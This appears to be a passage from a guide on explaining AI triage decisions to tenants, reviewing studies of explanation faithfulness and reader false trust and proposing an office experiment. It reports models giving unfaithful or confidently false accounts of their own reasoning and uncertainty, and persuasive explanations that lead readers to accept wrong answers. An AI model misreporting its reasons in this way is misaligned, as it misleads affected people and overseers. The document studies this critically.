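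### Saying why the model was unsure

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should explain why they are uncertain, in order to increase trust. For the office, a lead to follow would be more useful than increased trust. An employee would know which letters to check after reading "The mark is doubtful because two old letters about damp have different marks", but not after reading "65%".

The objection is that a model can make up its reasons for doubt as easily as its reasons for an answer. Ulmer and colleagues partly concede this, noting that explaining a model's predictions is already difficult and that researchers have no standard way to measure a model's uncertainty.

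In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations of their own uncertainty are faithful. They gave three models, each with 9 billion to 14 billion weights, a claim and two pieces of evidence, and asked each model to judge the claim and explain how conflicts or agreements in the text affected its certainty. Then they inserted a random word into the text, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the word. Faithful explanations would mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. When the researchers simply asked for reasons, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was between −0.03 and −0.13 for all three models on both datasets, meaning the explanations were slightly more likely to mention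 words that made less difference.

Sun and colleagues then used the model's attention to find the passages that seemed to matter and told the model to write about those. The correlations rose, but only to 0.10 at most. People who read the new explanations found them more helpful, which shows that the explanations were more plausible but is little evidence that they were faithful. The test is narrow, since even a faithful explanation might leave out a stray adjective. Still, the result gives the office no grounds for passing on a model's reasons for doubt without checking them.

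The office can check the model's explanations by rerunning the prompt. In its earlier test, 13 of 20 random orders of the old letters gave "not urgent". If the model's explanation is that two old letters conflict, the employee can remove one of them and repeat the 20 runs. If 19 or 20 runs now agree, the conflict was probably a cause of the varying results. If nothing changes, the letter to the tenant can still report that the mark was unstable, without giving a reason.

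### Two letters to the tenant

The left column of each table below contains a complete letter. This is the bad one:

| Letter | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Our advanced AI system carefully considered all the circumstances of your case. | No test could confirm this. The program had one letter and 40 examples. |
| It found that your damp is not urgent, because damp rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. | The model supplied this reason and nobody tested it. The sentence also turns a mark on a letter into a finding about a wall. |
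| The system is 93% accurate, so a mistake is unlikely. | 93% is correct for all 200 test letters, but it doesn't tell the tenant that a wrong "not urgent" mark leaves an urgent problem waiting. The office also knows that this particular mark is unstable. |
| Had you used the word "emergency", the result would have been different. | Reruns confirmed this, but it blames the tenant and teaches them a trick that may fail next time. |
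| Please be assured that we take damp very seriously. | This is reassurance without evidence. |
| If your circumstances change, you are welcome to write to us again. | A new letter would go to the same program. |

The good letter is 148 words long. The right column gives each sentence's mark and the evidence for it:

| Letter | Mark and evidence |
|---|---|
| A computer program marked your letter "not urgent". | Tested: office records |
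| Nobody here had read it or seen your damp. | Tested: office records |
| The program worked from 40 old letters. | Tested: the saved prompt |
| Two about damp made the difference: without them, yours came out "urgent". | Tested: reruns without both letters |
| We checked 166 letters that it marked "not urgent". | Tested: the error test |
| Ten were urgent, about 6 of every 100. | Tested: the same count |
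| For damp it was 2 of 12, too few to rely on. | Tested: the same count, with an interval from 5% to 45% |
| Your mark also changed in 7 of 20 reshuffles of the old letters, so we are not sure it is right. | Tested: among the 15 test letters with similarly unstable marks, 3 marks were wrong |
| We do not know what rule the program used. | Unknown |
| If the mark is wrong, we cannot name the exact source of the error. | Unknown |
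| "Urgent" means a danger to health. | Tested: the written policy |
| Dana Novak, repairs officer, can change the mark: 555 0142. | Tested: somebody rang the number |
| Tell her where the damp is, how far it has spread and whether anyone is ill. | Tested: under the policy, these facts can change the mark |
| She will read your letter by Friday. | Tested: she has agreed to |

The good letter includes no claim whose only source is the model. It leaves out the range of 3 to 11 of every 100, which the office should add if there is room.

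The two old letters made the difference to the mark, but they may not be the source of the error. Staff may have marked both correctly, and the model may have gone wrong in applying them to a worse case of damp. The sentence about the source of the error is therefore not evasive, though it may sound that way so soon after the one about the letters. If the office later finds a source it can name, such as a missing page, it should write again to tell the tenant.

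## Testing whether the explanation helps the reader

The office has evidence for nearly every sentence in the good letter, but nobody has tested the letter on a reader. The easiest test, asking some tenants whether they found the letter clear and trustworthy, would show very little about whether it had helped them.

### Felt understanding, trust and satisfaction

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 people and seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain predictions, such as those about credit risk or faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart both with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood the model that made the prediction and how much they trusted its prediction. The written explanations raised average self-rated understanding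 from 3.61 to 3.96 and self-rated trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

Truss and colleagues did not measure whether people understood the charts, could spot a wrong prediction or would act differently. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an "illusion" of understanding. Some of the extra trust may also have had little to do with the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and it ended its text about the circuit board by saying that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence could make someone trust the prediction more without helping them read the chart.

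Satisfaction has the same weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people rated from 1 to 7 how well a chatbot had justified its answers. When the chatbot gave an explanation, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. For wrong answers, an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. A tenant who is satisfied with the office's letter may likewise never ring the repairs officer about a dangerous wall.

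### Measuring what readers do

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. To measure it, a tester shows people answers that the tester knows to be right or wrong, and counts how many they accept:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / right answers shown

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

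Suppose tenants see 50 right marks and 50 wrong ones, and accept 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. They accept 80% of the right marks and 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 70 marks they accept, 30 are wrong, so false trust is 30/70, or 43%.

False trust can fall even when readers accept more wrong answers, which is the mistake that hurts them. If a new letter led the same tenants to accept 48 right marks and 33 wrong ones, false trust would fall to 41% (33 of the 81 accepted marks), but three more tenants would have accepted a wrong mark. False trust also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If only 6 marks in every 100 were wrong and tenants still accepted 80% of right marks and 60% of wrong ones, false trust would be under 5%. The office therefore can't compare its own false trust with a figure from an experiment in which half the answers were wrong.

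Another test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether readers can predict the model's answer to a changed case. It measures how well people understand the model, which is different from knowing when the model is wrong.

### Eight exam problems and five groups

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems plus four drawn at random, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

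One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they are not evidence of how R1 reached its answers.

| What people saw | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
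| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people judge whether it is right. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but in their results false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They suggest in a footnote that people in that group knew too little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

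The gap between the two acceptance rates roughly measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It was 6 points with the answer alone, 15 with a summary, 16 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either a full trace or arguments for and against. By this measure, every kind of explanation helped. Acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most to a tenant with dangerous damp, was lowest with arguments for and against. One-sided arguments were the only explanations that raised it above its level with the answer alone.

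These differences could easily be chance, because 25 people judging four wrong answers each make only 100 judgments. The 95% interval for the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 7, and the interval for the rise to 58.0% runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of 18. The true intervals are probably wider, because this calculation treats judgments by the same person as independent. There is somewhat better evidence that one-sided arguments and traces made people accept more right answers. The experiment gives an office a good reason to try stating the case against a mark as well as the case for it, but it is weak evidence that doing so works.

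The same experiment also casts doubt on asking readers whether an explanation helped. People called the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the traces 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this doesn't prove that finding it helpful made them careless. Still, an office that chose the letter readers rated most helpful could easily choose the most persuasive one.

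### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues used a larger sample and general-knowledge questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot, Theta, which got half of them wrong. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The last column is calculated from the other two.

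| What Theta gave | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so when people saw no explanation or sources, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. False trust still fell slightly, as it did in the experiment with exam problems. Both teams therefore have reason to worry about persuasive explanations, but the false trust figures don't support that worry.

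Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. People got 60.1% of the questions right when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may both click more and answer better. In the tenant's case, the office's written definition of "urgent" could serve as a source, since the tenant can compare it with the condition of the wall.

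Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. So at least some people read the explanations closely enough to notice a mistake.

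### Explanations that expose mistakes

An explanation can help people reject wrong answers only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Language models can justify a wrong answer about as convincingly as a right one, as the ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 show. A cruder program's explanations may make its errors easier to spot.

In 2019, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues asked 4,302 lay people whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal (*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, 2025). Some saw no AI prediction, some saw only a prediction, and some also saw the words that had counted most towards it, such as "normal" and "clear". The explanations helped most with sentences that people without AI usually got wrong. For these sentences, adding the explanation raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9% when the AI was right and from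 25% to 50% when it was wrong.

The second result is surprising because the explanation supported the wrong answer. Genc and colleagues suggest that odd explanations, such as listing "canal" or "left" as signs of an abnormality, made people think again. Their program was a simple classifier that weighed words. A language model asked to explain the same mistakes would probably have written something more sensible, and readers would have lost the warning. This is a practical reason for the office to report what changed the mark, even when it sounds unconvincing. The percentages don't describe individual readers, because the study scored each sentence by a majority vote of three people.

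Readers also benefit from being told what is wrong with an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one well supported and one of lower quality, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same pairs with accurate notes, for example that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without notes and in 165 (55%) with them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the notes came close to telling people which answer to choose, and six of the 21 participants made 180 of the comparisons. Even with this help, some people preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

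Lay readers can't be expected to notice factual errors in an explanation. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 9 experts and 11 lay people rate explanations of predictions about credit and diabetes, some from fixed templates and others from a language model. On a five-point scale, experts rated the model's explanations less accurate than the template ones (3.82 against 4.54). Lay people rated the model's explanations slightly more accurate (3.79 against 3.59), although that difference could be due to chance.

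Experts and lay people disagreed most clearly about explanations of which facts had counted most. The language model sometimes misread the direction of a chart, and experts gave its texts 2.35 for accuracy. Lay people gave them 3.29, lower than the templates' 3.91, but still preferred the model's texts overall. The groups were small, and raters within each group agreed little about accuracy, so the averages are only a rough guide. The office should test a letter on tenants to find out what it leads people to do, not whether its facts are right.

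### Predicting the answer to a changed case

In January 2026, Hong and Roth reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that a model's explanations help people predict its behaviour. They gave 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

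People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is roughly 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Language models making the same kind of prediction improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. So the study is decent evidence that explanations can contain useful information, but it does little to show that people can use it.

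The volunteers' comments suggest when an explanation helps people predict a model's answers. One volunteer predicted GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch because it had mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. Hong and Roth found that people predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the changed question. Persuasive details that were irrelevant to the next answer went with poor predictions, and some people abandoned a correct prediction after reading them.

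Later evidence is less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave five language models a conversation in which another model had behaved oddly or made a mistake, and asked them to predict the effect of edits. The other model's ordinary explanation did not improve their predictions. After that model was trained to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. The earlier study by Mayne and colleagues found clear gains, but it used structured cases such as patients' medical data, where a model may apply much the same criteria each time. Unusual behaviour in an open-ended conversation is harder to predict from a general account.

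These results are compatible with the finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers, because readers do different tasks in the two kinds of experiment. Suppose the model marks every letter about damp "not urgent" and gives the explanation "Damp is never urgent." A tenant who reads this can predict the mark on any other letter about damp. If they also believe it, they will accept a wrong mark on their own letter. The explanation is faithful, yet it leads the tenant to a worse decision. To avoid that, the tenant needs something to compare the model's criterion with, such as the office's definition of "urgent".

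### A test with the office's own letters

The office can run a small experiment with material it already has. In its error test, the office found 10 letters wrongly marked "not urgent". An employee takes those 10 letters and 10 that were marked correctly, removes anything that identifies the tenants, and prepares a reply to each in the same way as for the letter about damp.

The readers should be tenants who didn't write any of these letters. Each one judges eight cases, four with right marks and four with wrong ones, in random order. Each case includes a few details the letter's writer would have known but left out, such as how the wall smells, because real tenants can compare the reply with their own flat.

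The office randomly divides the readers into two groups. One gets the full explanation. The comparison group gets a plain notice: "Your letter was marked 'not urgent'. If you disagree, ring Dana Novak, 555 0142." Both groups need the telephone number, since otherwise the office would be testing the number as well as the explanation. For each case, readers do three things:

1. Decide whether to accept the mark or ring the repairs officer. A small bonus for each right decision gives them a reason to think about it.
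2. Predict the mark after one fact in the letter changes. The office knows the answer from reruns. It should choose changes so that half of them alter the mark, or readers could do well by always predicting the same mark.
3. Answer a factual question, such as whether anybody at the office has seen the damp.

The number of readers depends on the smallest effect the office wants to detect. Suppose it expects people with the plain notice to accept 55% of the wrong marks, and hopes the explanation will reduce this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments in each group is

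n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

Each reader judges four wrong marks, but a trusting reader will tend to accept all four. If judgments by the same reader correlate at 0.2, four of them provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The office therefore needs 68 readers in each group (170/2.5), or 136 in total. By the same calculation, an experiment with 25 readers per group could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 25 points or more.

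The office should stop using the letter if its readers accept more of the wrong marks than readers of the plain notice do. It shouldn't wait for a statistically significant difference, because the letter has to earn its place. If the letter really raised acceptance of wrong marks from 55% to 65%, this rule would catch it about 97% of the time. The rule would also reject about half of all letters that make no difference, but that costs little, since the plain notice is shorter. These invented results should stop the letter:

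| | Plain notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right marks | 70% | 85% |
| Acceptance of wrong marks | 55% | 62% |
| False trust | 44% | 42% |
| Average rating for clarity, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

With the office's real error rate, 1,000 "not urgent" marks would include about 60 wrong ones. The explanation would lead about four more of the tenants with wrong marks to accept an urgent problem as minor, but it would also prevent about 141 unnecessary calls. A manager might defend the explanation because it saves calls and has better ratings and lower false trust. However, the office gets that saving, while the four tenants would have been better off without the explanation.

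A letter that made readers dispute every mark would pass this rule, so the office should also check how readers respond to right marks. If acceptance falls by as many points for right marks as for wrong ones, the letter has only made people more suspicious in general. Readers of the good letter are told that nobody knows the program's rule, so their predictions may be no better than the comparison group's. If their predictions are worse, some sentence has misled them, and the employee should find out which changes they got wrong. For example, they may think that mentioning a child always changes the mark.

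Ten wrong marks are a narrow sample of the model's mistakes, so the office should also look at the results for each letter and repeat the test when it has found more mistakes. An office that can't recruit 136 readers can ask five or six tenants to read the letter and think aloud. Kim and colleagues started this way, with 16 people, to find out what their main experiment should test. Five or six readers are too few to show whether a letter reduces acceptance of wrong marks, but they can reveal a misleading sentence. If three of them think a surveyor has already inspected the damp, the office can rewrite the sentence that gave them that impression.
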